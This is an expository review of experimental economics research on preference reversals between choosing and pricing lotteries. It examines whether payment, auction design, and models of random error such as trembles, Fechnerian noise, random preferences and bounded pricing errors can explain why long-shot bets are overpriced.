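Experimenters have to play a gamble to pay people for its outcome, so experiments that introduce payment usually introduce play as well. Berg and colleagues separated the two in 2013. They gave every participant a $5 show-up fee and a flat $15. One group answered questions about gambles that were never played, while in another group the experimenters played out each decision for worthless points.

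Each group produced 55 reversals, out of 134 sets of answers without play and 141 with it. Without play, 46 of the reversals were standard and 9 were non-standard, compared with 35 and 20 with play. The model fit the answers badly in the group without play, but its misfit in the other group was small and well within what chance could produce. Berg and colleagues suggest that people take the task more seriously when they can use the outcomes to keep score.

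The change could come from better instructions, or from seeing the results of earlier answers, as much as from keeping score. Participants whose gambles were played learned how a random counteroffer would decide whether they sold a gamble and why an honest price was in their interest, and they worked through examples. The other participants were only asked for the smallest number of points they would accept.

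The fitted error rates are puzzling too. In the group with play, all the fitted error is in pricing (r = 0, s = 0.39), while in the pooled paid experiments most of it is in choosing. If these rates reflected real features of the two tasks, we would not expect payment to shift most of the error from pricing to choosing.

### Two auctions that both reward honesty

Braga analyses an experiment he ran with Starmer in 2001, in which the payment rule rewarded honesty throughout but the market differed. They randomly assigned participants to one of two auctions for selling lotteries:

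- In the second-price auction, the person who asks the least sells the lottery and receives the second-lowest asking price.
- In the second-to-last-price auction, everyone except the two people who ask the most sells, and they all receive the second-highest asking price.

Stating an honest price is the best strategy in both auctions, for the same reason as with a random counteroffer. Participants sold each lottery in five rounds and then chose between the lotteries once. The counts below use the prices from the fifth round.

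| | Second-price | Second-to-last-price |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P, priced P higher | 35 | 17 |
| Standard reversal | 16 | 30 |
| Non-standard reversal | 15 | 7 |
| Chose $, priced $ higher | 21 | 32 |
| Chose the P-bet | 59% | 55% |
| Priced the P-bet higher | 57% | 28% |
| p(1 − p), at most 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Best-fitting p, r, s | 0.65, 0.21, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.43, 0.00 |

The data from the second-price auction look like pure noise. Reversals make up 36% of the answers, but the two kinds are almost equally common, and the model fits exactly with believable error rates (Braga's own table swaps r and s). The other auction shows the familiar imbalance. The model's best fit there would make 86% of choices random, although the test that Braga applied to the 1971 data does not quite reject it (p = 0.11). When he limits the choice error rate to one third, which is still generous, he can reject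 the model at about the 1% level.

The two auctions' results differ by more than chance would easily explain, and nearly all of the difference is in the prices. People chose the P-bet about equally often after either auction, but they were twice as likely to price it above the other bet in the second-price auction. If paying for honest answers were enough to make reversals look like noise, both auctions should have produced the same pattern. Something about taking part in the market must have changed the prices.

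Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain this. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, compared a second-price auction with individual pricing, where each person faces a random counteroffer instead of other sellers. The two methods gave similar results on the first repetition but different results by the fifth.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, tested two ways a market might influence prices. They found little evidence that people moved their bids towards earlier market prices, but strong evidence that they lowered them after bad outcomes. This could explain the difference between the auctions. Most people in a second-price auction don't sell, so they keep the lottery, and a long shot usually pays nothing. In the other auction, most people sell, so they have fewer chances to be disappointed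 by a long shot and less reason to lower its price.

Falling prices for long shots would remove standard reversals whether or not the new prices were closer to what people really preferred. Braga and colleagues found that a little market experience removed the usual imbalance and that more experience created the opposite one. If the market were only correcting mistakes, prices should have stopped falling once they agreed with people's choices. The even split after five rounds of the second-price auction may therefore have been temporary, occurring while prices were still falling.

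## What do the standard models of choice error predict about reversals?

The two-error-rate model includes a rate at which people put two prices in the wrong order, but it doesn't explain how errors arise in each price, so that rate can take whatever value fits the data. Economists who study noisy choice have built more detailed models to explain why people answer the same question differently on different days. If one of these models also described pricing, it would limit how much more common one kind of reversal could be than the other.

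### Where the randomness enters

V(X) is the value that a person's core theory gives to lottery X. Without randomness, the person chooses X over Y whenever V(X) is greater than V(Y).

The simplest addition is a tremble, a fixed probability of picking the less preferred option. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used it to compare expected utility theory with its rivals. If t is the probability of a tremble, then:

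probability of choosing X when V(X) > V(Y) = 1 − t

The probability of error does not depend on the size of the difference between V(X) and V(Y), so someone who finds X slightly better than Y errs as often as someone who finds it far better. Camerer and Harless used the same t for every person and every question.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, put the noise into the comparison instead. The person chooses X if

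V(X) − V(Y) + ε > 0

where ε is a random error, usually normal with a mean of zero. If its standard deviation is σ, the probability of choosing X is Φ((V(X) − V(Y))/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Close comparisons often go wrong and easy ones rarely do. Economists call this Fechnerian error, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner.

In the random preference model of Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, nobody makes a mistake. Each person has a collection of preference orderings, which we can think of as moods that differ in caution or optimism. Every question draws one ordering at random, and the person answers exactly as that ordering requires:

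probability of choosing X = total probability of the orderings that rank X above Y

Any ties split evenly. The idea is older than the 1995 paper. Braga notes that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak presented both Fechnerian and random-preference versions of expected utility in 1963.

### Missing a clearly better option

The models differ most when one option is better in every respect. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, give the example of two coin tosses. One pays €20 or nothing, and the other pays €20 or 5 cents. With a tremble, people pick the worse toss as often as they pick the worse option in any other pair. With Fechnerian error, they should pick it far more often, because the two tosses are worth almost the same. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the difference is 2.5 cents, so noise with a standard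 deviation of €1 leads to the wrong choice 49% of the time. With random preferences, people never pick the worse toss, because every preference ordering ranks more money above less.

*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compared these predictions with real choices. In the experiment, 92 people chose between the same 45 pairs of lotteries twice. In 40 of the pairs, neither lottery was better in every respect, and people changed their answer 18.4% of the time. In the other five pairs, one lottery was clearly better, and people chose the worse one 13 times out of 920 (1.4%).

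A single tremble rate can't explain both the 18.4% switching rate and the 13 clearly inferior choices. A person switches by trembling on exactly one of the two occasions, so a switching rate of 18.4% requires t to be about 0.10, which would produce about 94 clearly inferior choices. The Fechnerian model also predicts too many inferior choices, because the two options' average winnings mostly differed less in these pairs than in the others. Random preference predicts none, so it can account for the 13 only if a small tremble is added.

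A defender of Fechnerian error could reply that people discard an obviously inferior lottery before they compare values. This would solve the model's problem here, but it would add a stage to the decision.

Researchers have not found one error model that suits everybody. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) combined nine theories of preference with either a tremble or Fechnerian error. They fitted every combination separately to each of 80 people, whom Orme and Hey had asked the same 100 questions twice, several days apart. For many people, nearly all the top-ranked combinations used a tremble, whichever theory of preference they included, and for many others nearly all used Fechnerian error. These rankings show which error model fits a person better, but not whether either fits well. In the other studies that Braga reviews, a tremble on its own does badly, and the best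 results come from adding a small tremble to one of the other models.

### A price is not a choice between two options

These models all describe how someone chooses between two lotteries, so they need a further assumption to predict the price that person would put on either one. Accounts of preference reversal often leave this assumption out.

Braga points out that naming a selling price amounts to choosing one gamble from a long list. When the buyer makes a random counteroffer, each asking price gives the seller a different gamble, with its own chance of selling the lottery rather than playing it. For a lottery with a £32 prize, a seller who answers in whole pence can choose from 3,201 prices.

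A tremble is the chance of taking the worse of two options, so it doesn't determine which of 3,201 prices a trembling person would name. We could break the task into a series of choices between the lottery and a sure sum, but then the same tremble produces overpricing or underpricing depending on the order of the sums, which the model doesn't specify. Take someone who values a lottery at £6.50 and trembles in 5% of choices. If the sums fall from £20 in steps of £1 until this person chooses the lottery, the price ends up too high about 51% of the time, because there are 14 chances to stop too early. If the sums rise from £1 until the person chooses the money, the price ends up too low about 26% of the time. We could instead assume that a lapse produces any price up to the prize, which would tend to favour the long shot.

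Fechnerian error has a similar problem. A person making a chain of noisy choices may choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and never settle on a price. The natural remedy is to give each lottery its own error. The person then perceives the lottery's value with some noise and states the sum of money that seems equally good, so repeated prices scatter around the true certainty equivalent. This extension is reasonable but goes beyond what Orme and Hey assumed, since they needed only one error for the difference between two lotteries.

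Random preference is the easiest model to extend to prices, because a single ordering ranks everything on the list. The person draws an ordering and states the certainty equivalent it implies. We still have to assume that pricing draws from the same orderings as choosing, with the same probabilities. Loomes and colleagues treat this as a working assumption and acknowledge that others are possible.

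### A limit on Fechnerian pricing

Suppose each price equals the bet's true value plus an error, and the errors for the two bets are independent. Suppose also that each error is symmetric about zero, so a price is as likely to be too high by any given amount as too low by that amount. Then a person who truly values the P-bet more will price the $-bet higher at most half the time, whatever the variances of the errors.

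Let d be the amount by which the P-bet's true value exceeds the $-bet's. Let D be the error in the $-bet's price minus the error in the P-bet's price. The $-bet gets the higher price only when D is greater than d.

Because the errors are independent and symmetric, reversing the signs of both leaves their probabilities unchanged and turns D into −D. So D is as likely to be above d as below −d. Since d is positive, D can't be both, which means the two equal probabilities add up to at most 1 and neither can exceed one half.

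The person in the earlier example, who valued the P-bet at £8 and the $-bet at £6, priced the $-bet higher about 26% of the time. If we raise the standard deviation of the $-bet's price from £3 to an unrealistic £30, the figure rises to 47%, and more noise would bring it closer to 50%. The 50% limit also holds if the noise affects utility instead of money, because converting both noisy utilities into money doesn't change which is higher.

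Reversals can still be lopsided under this limit. Someone who always chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet with enormous noise would make a standard reversal nearly half the time and never make a non-standard one. But Fechnerian error can't explain a person who prefers the P-bet and usually prices the $-bet higher.

The same reasoning applies to a group. The 173 students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment priced the P-bet higher in 11.6% of cases. Students who truly preferred the P-bet should have priced it higher at least half the time, so they can have truly preferred it in at most 23.2% of cases. Yet students chose the P-bet in 51% of cases. Even if they chose it whenever they truly preferred it, the remaining 27.8 percentage points must have come from the 76.8% of cases in which they truly preferred the $-bet. They therefore chose the wrong bet in at least 36% of those cases,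 and the rate is that low only if they never misranked the prices in them. The two-error-rate model needed a choice error rate of 46%, so the difficulty is smaller but remains.

The assumption of symmetry matters. Suppose the same person prices the P-bet at £8 51% of the time and at £4 otherwise, and prices the $-bet at £6 51% of the time and at £20 otherwise. Both median prices are correct, but the $-bet gets the higher price about 74% of the time. To explain frequent overpricing with noise, we would therefore need a reason for the noise to be asymmetric, such as limits on how low or high a price can go.

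The variances, by contrast, can take any values, which helps because a lottery does not seem to carry a fixed amount of noise. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, gave 138 students repeated choices between a bet and a series of steadily better alternatives. The $-bet was a 25% chance of £40, and the P-bet was either a 90% or a 65% chance of £10. People choose the bet less often as the alternative improves, and more noise makes this decline more gradual. The $-bet appeared noisier when the alternatives were sure sums, but the P-bet appeared noisier when they were lotteries with a small chance of £60. If each bet had its own fixed noise, the same one should have appeared noisier in both series.

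### Reversals without mistakes

Random preferences can produce both this change in noisiness and reversals. Let g be the probability that a person chooses the P-bet, and h the probability that they price it higher. These can differ even though every ordering that favours the P-bet also gives it the higher certainty equivalent, because a person uses one ordering to judge both bets when choosing, but a separately drawn ordering for each price.

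Braga shows this with a person who has two equally likely orderings. Under one, the P-bet is worth £1 and the $-bet is worth £2. Under the other, they are worth £3 and £4. The $-bet is worth more under both, so the person never chooses the P-bet, and g is 0. But a quarter of the time, the person draws the £3 value when pricing the P-bet and the £2 value when pricing the $-bet, so h is 0.25.

A more realistic case uses the 0.8 chance of £12 and the 0.25 chance of £50 from the start. Suppose a person's utility from winning £*y* is *y* raised to the power *a*, where a lower *a* means more dislike of risk. For each question, *a* is drawn at random from five equally likely values.

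| a | Value of the P-bet | Value of the $-bet | Bet chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | £8.27 | £4.96 | P-bet |
| 0.7 | £8.72 | £6.90 | P-bet |
| 0.8 | £9.08 | £8.84 | P-bet |
| 0.9 | £9.36 | £10.72 | $-bet |
| 1.0 | £9.60 | £12.50 | $-bet |

Someone who stayed in the same row for all three questions would never make a reversal. If a new row is drawn for each question, the person chooses the P-bet in three of the five rows, so g is 0.60. The P-bet's price is higher in 13 of the 25 equally likely pairs of prices, so h is 0.52. The person makes a standard reversal 29% of the time (0.60 × 0.48) and a non-standard one 21% of the time (0.40 × 0.52). About half of all sets of answers are therefore reversals, even though the person never makes a mistake, but the two kinds occur at fairly similar rates.

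The table also shows why the noisiness of answers can depend on the question. The $-bet's value in money ranges from £4.96 to £12.50, while the P-bet's ranges only from £8.27 to £9.60. Suppose we ask instead for a probability equivalent, the chance of a fixed larger prize that the person finds as good as the bet. If the larger prize is £100, the answers range from 12.5% to 16.5% for the $-bet and from 9.6% to 22.4% for the P-bet, so the P-bet's answers now vary more. Loomes and colleagues derive this switch as a general prediction for people whose orderings differ in their attitude to risk. The basic Fechnerian model predicts no switch, because the lottery with the more variable money equivalents should also have the more variable probability equivalents.

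### How far apart can choosing and pricing be?

In a random preference model, the share of standard reversals minus the share of non-standard ones equals the average of g minus the average of h. So the model can explain a large imbalance only if h can be far below g.

Braga worked out how far apart they can be if every ordering obeys expected utility theory. For any g, h can lie anywhere between

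g²/2 and 1 − (1 − g)²/2

If a person chooses each bet half the time, h can be anything from 0.125 to 0.875. His proof finds the lower limit by constrained minimisation, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The P-bet's price comes from an ordering A and the $-bet's price from an ordering B, and with probability g² both orderings favour the P-bet. The $-bet's price is then below the value that B gives the P-bet, so the P-bet gets the higher price if A values it at least as highly as B does. A and B are random draws from the same set, so this happens at least half the time. The upper limit follows from the same argument with the bets swapped.

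These limits are looser than the Fechnerian one. Someone who always chooses the P-bet must still price it higher at least half the time. But someone who chooses it 80% of the time could price the $-bet higher 68% of the time.

Even so, the 173 students are slightly outside the range. They chose the P-bet 51% of the time, so they should have priced it higher at least 13% of the time, but they did so only 11.6% of the time. Differences between people can't explain this shortfall, because the average of g² is always at least as large as the square of the average g, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Braga fitted the model to five well-known data sets, including this one, and could not reject it for any of them when he allowed every possible collection of orderings. The model reproduced three of the data sets exactly.

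### What the orderings would have to look like

But a large gap between g and h requires very strange orderings. Braga illustrates the lower limit with a P-bet offering an 81% chance of £5 and a $-bet offering a 19% chance of £18, priced in whole pounds. h is smallest when the orderings that favour the P-bet put the P-bet at £1 and the $-bet at £0, or at £2 and £1, and so on up to £5 and £4, all with equal probability. In the remaining orderings, the P-bet is worth nothing and the $-bet is worth £5 or more. A person who chose each bet equally often would then value an 81% chance of £5 at nothing half the time, and at the full £5 one time in ten.

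Less extreme gaps need odd orderings too. In another of Braga's examples, g is two thirds and h is one third, but the person values a very safe P-bet at £1, £3 or £5 with equal probability. The ordering that gives the P-bet its lowest value also gives the $-bet its highest. A change in someone's attitude to risk would not do this, because it moves the values of both bets in the same direction, as the table of five values shows.

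Braga simulated more sensible orderings, with utility again a power of the amount won. He drew the power from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, which kept it positive, and tried many ranges and shapes. He used five pairs of bets typical of reversal experiments, such as a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. The gap between g and h was always less than 20 percentage points, and less than 10 when g was below 0.75. When g was near one half, h was too.

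The gap stays small because a P-bet is almost certain to pay out. If it were a sure sum, every ordering would value it at the same amount. The person would then price it above the $-bet exactly as often as they would choose it, so g and h would be equal. The gap can be larger when the P-bet's value varies more from one ordering to another, but a 97% chance of £8 is worth close to £8 under any ordinary attitude to risk.

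The gap in the data is often larger than in the simulations. It was 39 percentage points among the 173 students and 23 in Grether and Plott's unpaid group. The simulated gap is below 20 points for every individual, so no mixture of such people could produce those averages. Grether and Plott's paid group had a gap of 18 points, but only 36% of its choices favoured the P-bet, so at most 48% of its members could have had a g above 0.75. That would keep the average gap below 15 points. Chance could explain the difference between that and 18, but only if nearly everyone were at the limit of what the simulations allow.

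Braga also tested the model by requiring the average h to be at least a certain fraction of the average g. With a fraction of 0.78, he could reject the model at the 1% level for all five sets of data. The choice of fraction is a matter of judgement, but 0.78 is a fairly weak requirement, since h is 87% of g in the table of five values. The model can explain the results of the second-price auction, where choices and prices favoured the P-bet about equally often. The gap of 27 points in the second-to-last-price auction is again larger than the simulations produced.

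Of the two main results in Braga's working paper, the limits on h deserve more trust, because readers can check them for themselves. The simulations are numerical approximations for one family of utility functions, and Braga accepts that other orderings people might find reasonable could produce larger gaps. Anyone who wants to rescue the model would have to describe those orderings, which would probably need to raise the value of the long shot while lowering that of the P-bet. Supposing that pricing tends to put people in moods that favour long shots would not help, because that would concede the rival view that the task helps to construct the answer.

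## Can pricing noise that depends on a lottery's payoffs explain overpriced long shots?

If someone prefers the P-bet, symmetric pricing errors can't make them price the $-bet higher more than half the time. But someone who understands a lottery should not sell it for less than its worst prize or demand more than its best one, and errors can't stay symmetric near those limits.

MacCrimmon and Smith argued that these limits could produce the usual imbalance, in an unpublished 1986 paper that Loomes and Pogrebna recount. They supposed that people are often unsure what a lottery is worth to them and state some price from the range that isn't obviously wrong. Suppose someone values both a 0.8 chance of £12 (the P-bet) and a 0.25 chance of £50 (the long shot) at about £8. Either price could be up to £8 too low, but the P-bet's price can be at most £4 too high, while the long shot's can be up to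 £42 too high.

This argument gives the direction of the errors but not their size, because it doesn't say how people pick a price from the range.

### Prices picked at random

Braga works through an extreme case in which people sometimes name a price unrelated to the lottery's value, with any sum between zero and the prize equally likely. His P-bet is a 97% chance of £8, and his $-bet is a 31% chance of £32.

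If both prices are random, the $-bet's price is above £8 three quarters of the time, and is then always the higher of the two. In the remaining quarter, both prices lie between zero and £8, and each is equally likely to be higher. Overall, the $-bet gets the higher price 87.5% of the time. A person who truly prefers the P-bet therefore misranks the prices 87.5% of the time, while a person who truly prefers the $-bet misranks them only 12.5% of the time. The two-error-rate model excludes this difference because it assumes the same pricing error rate for both groups.

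Braga also gives a formula for milder cases. Let q be the probability that a price is random, and suppose that all other prices are correct. If the prizes are y(P) and y($) and the true values are v(P) and v($), a person who prefers the P-bet misranks the prices with probability

q² × [1 − y(P)/2y($)] + q(1 − q) × [(y($) − v(P))/y($) + v($)/y(P)]

The q² term covers the case where both prices are random. The rest covers the cases where only one price is random, and either the long shot's random price is higher than the P-bet's true value or the P-bet's random price is lower than the long shot's true value.

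Suppose a fifth of prices are random. Someone who values the P-bet at £7 and the $-bet at £6 then prices them in the wrong order 28% of the time, but someone who values them at £7 and £9 does so only 4% of the time. If people also choose at random a fifth of the time, they pick the wrong bet in one choice out of ten. In a group split evenly between these two kinds of people, 17% of answers are standard reversals and 5% are non-standard. In the two-error-rate model, an even split would make the two kinds of reversal equally common.

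People would have to be far more careless to match the 1971 data. The person with values of £7 and £6 prices the long shot higher half the time only if about 40% of prices are random, and 80% of the time only if 80% are. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students were also more consistent than random pricing would predict. Even if every price were random, a student who judged six pairs like Braga's would have a 45% chance of never pricing the P-bet higher, but 70% of the students never did.

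### Errors that stay between the best and worst prizes

A lottery's limits can matter even when people take its value into account. In *Stochastic expected utility theory*, Blavatskyy (2007) proposed that people make random errors when they work out a lottery's expected utility, but that the result never falls outside the range from the utility of its worst outcome to that of its best. Errors are then likely to make people overvalue a lottery worth little more than its worst outcome and undervalue one worth nearly as much as its best. He reports that the theory fits data from ten experiments at least as well as cumulative prospect theory, the standard theory in which people distort probabilities.

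A simple version in money shows the effect. Suppose someone values a 0.8 chance of £12 at £9 and a 0.25 chance of £50 at £8. Their pricing errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of £3 and £8, but truncated so that no price falls outside the lottery's range of payoffs. The average price is then about £8.15 for the P-bet and £10.30 for the long shot. This person prefers the P-bet but prices the long shot higher about 59% of the time, whereas symmetric errors would keep that figure below 50%.

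Blavatskyy took a different route in a model published in 2009, which Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, set out and test. It starts with choice. For lotteries A and B, let C be the best lottery that neither A nor B falls short of in any respect. The person chooses A over B with probability

φ(u(A) − u(C)) ÷ [φ(u(A) − u(C)) + φ(u(B) − u(C))]

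where u is expected utility and φ is a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. Each option is judged by how far it exceeds what the two have in common. If B is worse than A in every respect, C is simply B, so the person never chooses B.

When someone chooses between a sure sum x and a lottery that pays y with probability w and otherwise nothing, the two options share a w chance of x. If the utility of nothing is zero, the sure sum's advantage is (1 − w)u(x), because it still pays when the lottery does not. The lottery's advantage is w(u(y) − u(x)), because it pays y instead of x when it wins. As x rises from zero to y, the probability of choosing the sure sum rises from 0 to 1.

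Blavatskyy uses this rising probability to define a probabilistic certainty equivalent. The probability that the stated price is x or less equals the probability that the person would choose x over the lottery. Each stated price is one random draw from this distribution.

Every price therefore lies between zero and the prize. But if φ is always increasing, the two advantages have equal weight exactly when u(x) = w × u(y), which makes x the true certainty equivalent. Half of the prices are above this value and half are below it, so the boundaries affect how far prices are from the true value but not how often they are above or below it.

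Suppose a person cares only about average winnings and φ leaves each advantage unchanged. A 0.8 chance of £12 (the P-bet) and a 0.2 chance of £48 (the long shot) are both worth £9.60 to this person, who chooses each half the time. The average stated price is £8.61 for the P-bet and £13.57 for the long shot, but the long shot gets the higher price only 55% of the time. Standard reversals occur 27% of the time and non-standard ones 23%. With a safer P-bet, such as a 0.97 chance of £8 against an equally valuable chance of £32, the long shot gets the higher price 52% of the time.

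The same person makes a strong reversal 21% of the time, because 43% of prices for the long shot exceed £12. So the model easily produces strong reversals, but it limits how often they can occur, because someone who truly values the long shot at less than the P-bet's prize will price it above that prize less than half the time.

Ordinary misranking also has a limit, because a quarter of the time a person who prefers the P-bet will price it above its true value and the long shot below its true value, which puts the prices in the right order. The long shot can therefore get the higher price at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% if errors are symmetric. Blavatskyy (2014) later modified Fechnerian error to rule out choices of clearly inferior lotteries, and reports that this version can also produce preference reversals.

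### Asking for a chance instead of a sum

MacCrimmon and Smith saw that their argument should work in reverse for probability equivalents. Suppose the experimenter asks what chance of winning $80 is as good as each bet. The P-bet is a 70% chance of $12, and the $-bet is a 25% chance of $40. A person who cares only about average winnings should answer 10.5% for the P-bet and 12.5% for the $-bet. An answer isn't obviously too high until it reaches 70% for the P-bet or 25% for the $-bet. The P-bet therefore has more room for overvaluation, so non-standard reversals should be more common than standard ones.

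Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, tested this and found both patterns. Their bets were a 70% chance of A$24 and a 25% chance of A$80. According to figures that Collins and James reproduce, 50% of answers were standard reversals and 1% were non-standard when people valued the bets in money. When people valued them as chances of winning a larger prize, 5% were standard and 18% were non-standard.

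The experiment also measured how unsure people were. *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, a later paper also by Butler and Loomes, shows one way to do this. Its participants compared a lottery with an alternative that got steadily better or worse, and said each time whether they "definitely" or "probably" preferred one of them. A person was taken to be unsure over the range where they answered "probably". Loomes and Pogrebna describe the 2007 results as some evidence that people's uncertainty varied as MacCrimmon and Smith had suggested.

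The turnaround is impressive because few theories had predicted it, but either noise or bias could explain it. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) presents Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, known as the compatibility hypothesis, that people give more weight to the feature of a bet that is in the same units as the answer. If people give too much weight to prizes when they answer in money, they should give too much weight to probabilities when they answer in probabilities. That bias would also favour the P-bet and lead to non-standard reversals.

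Collins and James ran a larger test in which 60 people each made 90 decisions and were paid for one picked at random. Participants valued bets in four ways and also chose between them. For money prices, the experimenters used the usual procedure with a random counteroffer. For probabilities, they reversed the trade. For example, a participant could start with cash and state the smallest chance of winning $40 for which they would give it up. A computer drew a chance at random and made the exchange if the drawn chance was higher than the stated one.

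Collins and James fitted Blavatskyy's model to each person's choices and valuations together, using one number for attitude to risk and another for noise. The table compares the model's predictions with what people did.

| What participants stated | Standard, actual | Standard, fitted | Non-standard, actual | Non-standard, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of money as good as the bet | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
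| A chance of the bet's prize as good as a sum of cash | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| A chance of the bet's prize as good as a given chance of $80 | 8% | 5% | 33% | 37% |
| A chance of $80 as good as the bet | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In the second and third rows, each pair of bets allowed only one kind of reversal, so the imbalance there partly reflects the design. The fairest comparison is between money prices and chances of $80, where both kinds were possible for every pair. The model matches the chances of $80 almost perfectly but misses the imbalance in money prices. Its predictions there, 21% and 20%, are nearly equal because, as the worked example shows, stretching the long shot's prices upwards makes some of them very high but doesn't make them exceed the P-bet's price much more often.

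Collins and James conclude that the form of the answer and random choice together explain preference reversals. When people state probabilities instead of money prices, many of the reversals disappear, and random choice accounts for those that remain. This is a reasonable summary of their results, but it means noise explains only the reversals that occur about equally often in each direction. Something outside the model must explain the imbalance in money prices, which was the original puzzle.

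Collins and James's results also weaken the evidence that the usual imbalance between standard and non-standard reversals can switch direction. They included Butler and Loomes's two bets, with the amounts halved and in US dollars. When people valued these bets as chances of winning $80, 22% of answers were standard reversals and 15% were non-standard, so the usual imbalance shrank but did not reverse. Non-standard reversals clearly outnumbered standard ones in only one pair, by 35% to 7%. Collins and James suggest that the stakes in this pair may be closest to those of the earlier experiment, but its P-bet paid $29.40 on average and its $-bet only $17.50, whereas the two bets in a pair usually have similar average payoffs.

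Another result is hard to explain as noise around one stable set of values. Collins and James estimated each person's attitude to risk separately from money prices, probabilities and choices, and the three estimates were unrelated, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03. The estimates of noise were related, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64, so someone who was erratic in one task tended to be erratic in another. Estimates from a few dozen answers are rough, which would weaken any correlation, but the correlations in noise were still visible.

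### Changing the range of allowed prices

If the limits on a price shape its errors, moving the limits should change the prices. In *Range effects and lottery pricing*, Blavatskyy and Köhler (2009) asked 60 students in Zurich to price 15 lotteries twice. In the standard task, they could state any price from zero to the prize. In the restricted task, they had to choose from a narrower interval centred on the lottery's average payout, and the random counteroffer came from the same interval.

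One lottery gave an 11% chance of 400 Swiss francs, an average payout of 44 francs. In the standard task, 22 of the 60 students asked for at least 88 francs, twice that average. In the restricted task, 88 was the highest price allowed, so students with fixed values above 88 should all have asked for exactly 88, but only 7 students did. Many who had asked for more than the limit must have moved to a price below it.

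Restricting the range of prices lowered the prices of long shots, which had a low ceiling, and raised the prices of safe bets, which had a high floor. For a 10% chance of 70 francs, 29 students gave a price below the limit in the restricted task and a higher price in the standard task, while only 5 gave a higher price in the restricted task. For an 89% chance of 40 francs, where the restricted task allowed prices from 31.20 to 40 francs, 30 students gave a higher price in the restricted task than in the standard one, and 7 gave a lower price.

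Blavatskyy and Köhler also counted prices close to the limit, within a tenth of the interval's length, because the students might have avoided the end of the scale. Across 13 lotteries, 224 prices in the standard task were near or beyond the limit, compared with 128 near it in the restricted task. Avoiding the ends could explain only a small part of the difference.

Prices were noisy. For two lotteries with even chances, the standard and restricted tasks were identical, yet students gave the same price both times in only 41% of cases. But ordinary noise would not make prices move towards the middle of whatever interval the experimenter allowed. Blavatskyy and Köhler instead suggest that people search for a price by comparing the lottery with a sum of money, raising the sum if they prefer the lottery or lowering it if they prefer the money, until their preference switches. The price they state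 is the average of the last two sums.

When someone searches for a price by considering lower and lower sums, a random slip leaves the price too high, as trembles do in a series of choices. The range of allowed prices can affect where the search starts. Someone who values a lottery at £8 might start at £25 if prices can go up to £50, but at £8 if they can go up only to £16. Slips would distort the price less with the narrower range.

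A range can also influence people who aren't asked to state a price. Butler and Loomes describe an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which participants ranked lotteries alongside sure sums. The same two lotteries appeared in a list of mostly better lotteries and in a list of mostly worse ones. The sure sums ranked equal to these two lotteries were about 50% higher in the list of mostly worse ones.

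These findings support MacCrimmon and Smith's claim that ranges matter, but they somewhat weaken the noise account. Errors that depend on a lottery's best and worst prizes can still be errors around its value, because those prizes are part of the lottery. The interval in the restricted task, however, was part of the question. If the typical answer changes with the question, procedure invariance fails, which is why Slovic thinks people construct their preferences.

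The experiment with students in Zurich shows that a good part of the high pricing of long shots depends on letting people state high prices. It can't show how many reversals a narrower price range would prevent, because the students did not choose between lotteries.

### Misreading the odds and the prize

Noise can also enter earlier, when a person takes in the numbers. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) propose in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* that the brain stores an imprecise version of each prize and each probability. In their theory, people want to maximise their average winnings, and they allow for the imprecision by moving each stored value towards the values they usually encounter. This is the best policy because an unusually low stored value is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

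Suppose that the chances people usually meet are centred on 50%, and that people shift their reading of each chance a fifth of the way towards even odds, measured in log odds. They would then typically read a 25% chance as 29% and an 80% chance as 75%. If they read the prizes correctly, they would value a 25% chance of £50 at about £14.70 instead of £12.50, and an 80% chance of £12 at about £9.00 instead of £9.60. They would overvalue long shots and undervalue safe bets even without a limit on the price.

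The same correction applies to prizes, so people should understate unusually large ones. Khaw and colleagues tested this by asking people several times what they would pay for each lottery, using a wide range of prizes and probabilities. For a given chance of a gain, people offered a smaller fraction of the lottery's average payout as the prize grew, most strongly when the chance was very low. A range that grows in proportion to the prize would leave this fraction unchanged. A model with noise in prizes, probabilities and responses fitted the answers much better than one in which people were imprecise only about each lottery's average payout.

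This theory is attractive because it ties average errors to the scatter in repeated answers. But it explains why people price long shots above their average winnings, not why they price them higher than their own choices imply. If people misread a 25% chance as 29% when they price a long shot, they should misread it the same way when they choose, which would make the long shot more appealing in both tasks. To produce standard reversals, the noise or corrections would have to differ between pricing and choosing. Noise in selecting a response is the natural candidate, since naming a sum is harder than picking one of two options, but Khaw and colleagues studied only prices.

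### Noise or bias?

Whether an error that usually raises the price counts as noise is partly a matter of definition. Blavatskyy's 2009 model and Lichtenstein and Slovic's account both allow the average price of a long shot to be too high, but they differ on the cause. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, people start from the prize and adjust too little, so they could overprice a long shot by the same amount every time. In Blavatskyy's model, boundaries shape random errors, so overpricing occurs only if a person's prices vary, and someone who stated prices with perfect precision would not overprice.

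So the noise account predicts that erratic people should make more reversals. We can check this with Collins and James's data because some of their questions exposed mistakes directly, such as asking more for a 33% chance of $40 than for a 40% chance of $40. The number of such mistakes in a person's money prices was unrelated to the number of reversals they made (a correlation of −0.02). A sample of 60 people could have been too small to detect a weak link, but it would probably have revealed a strong one.

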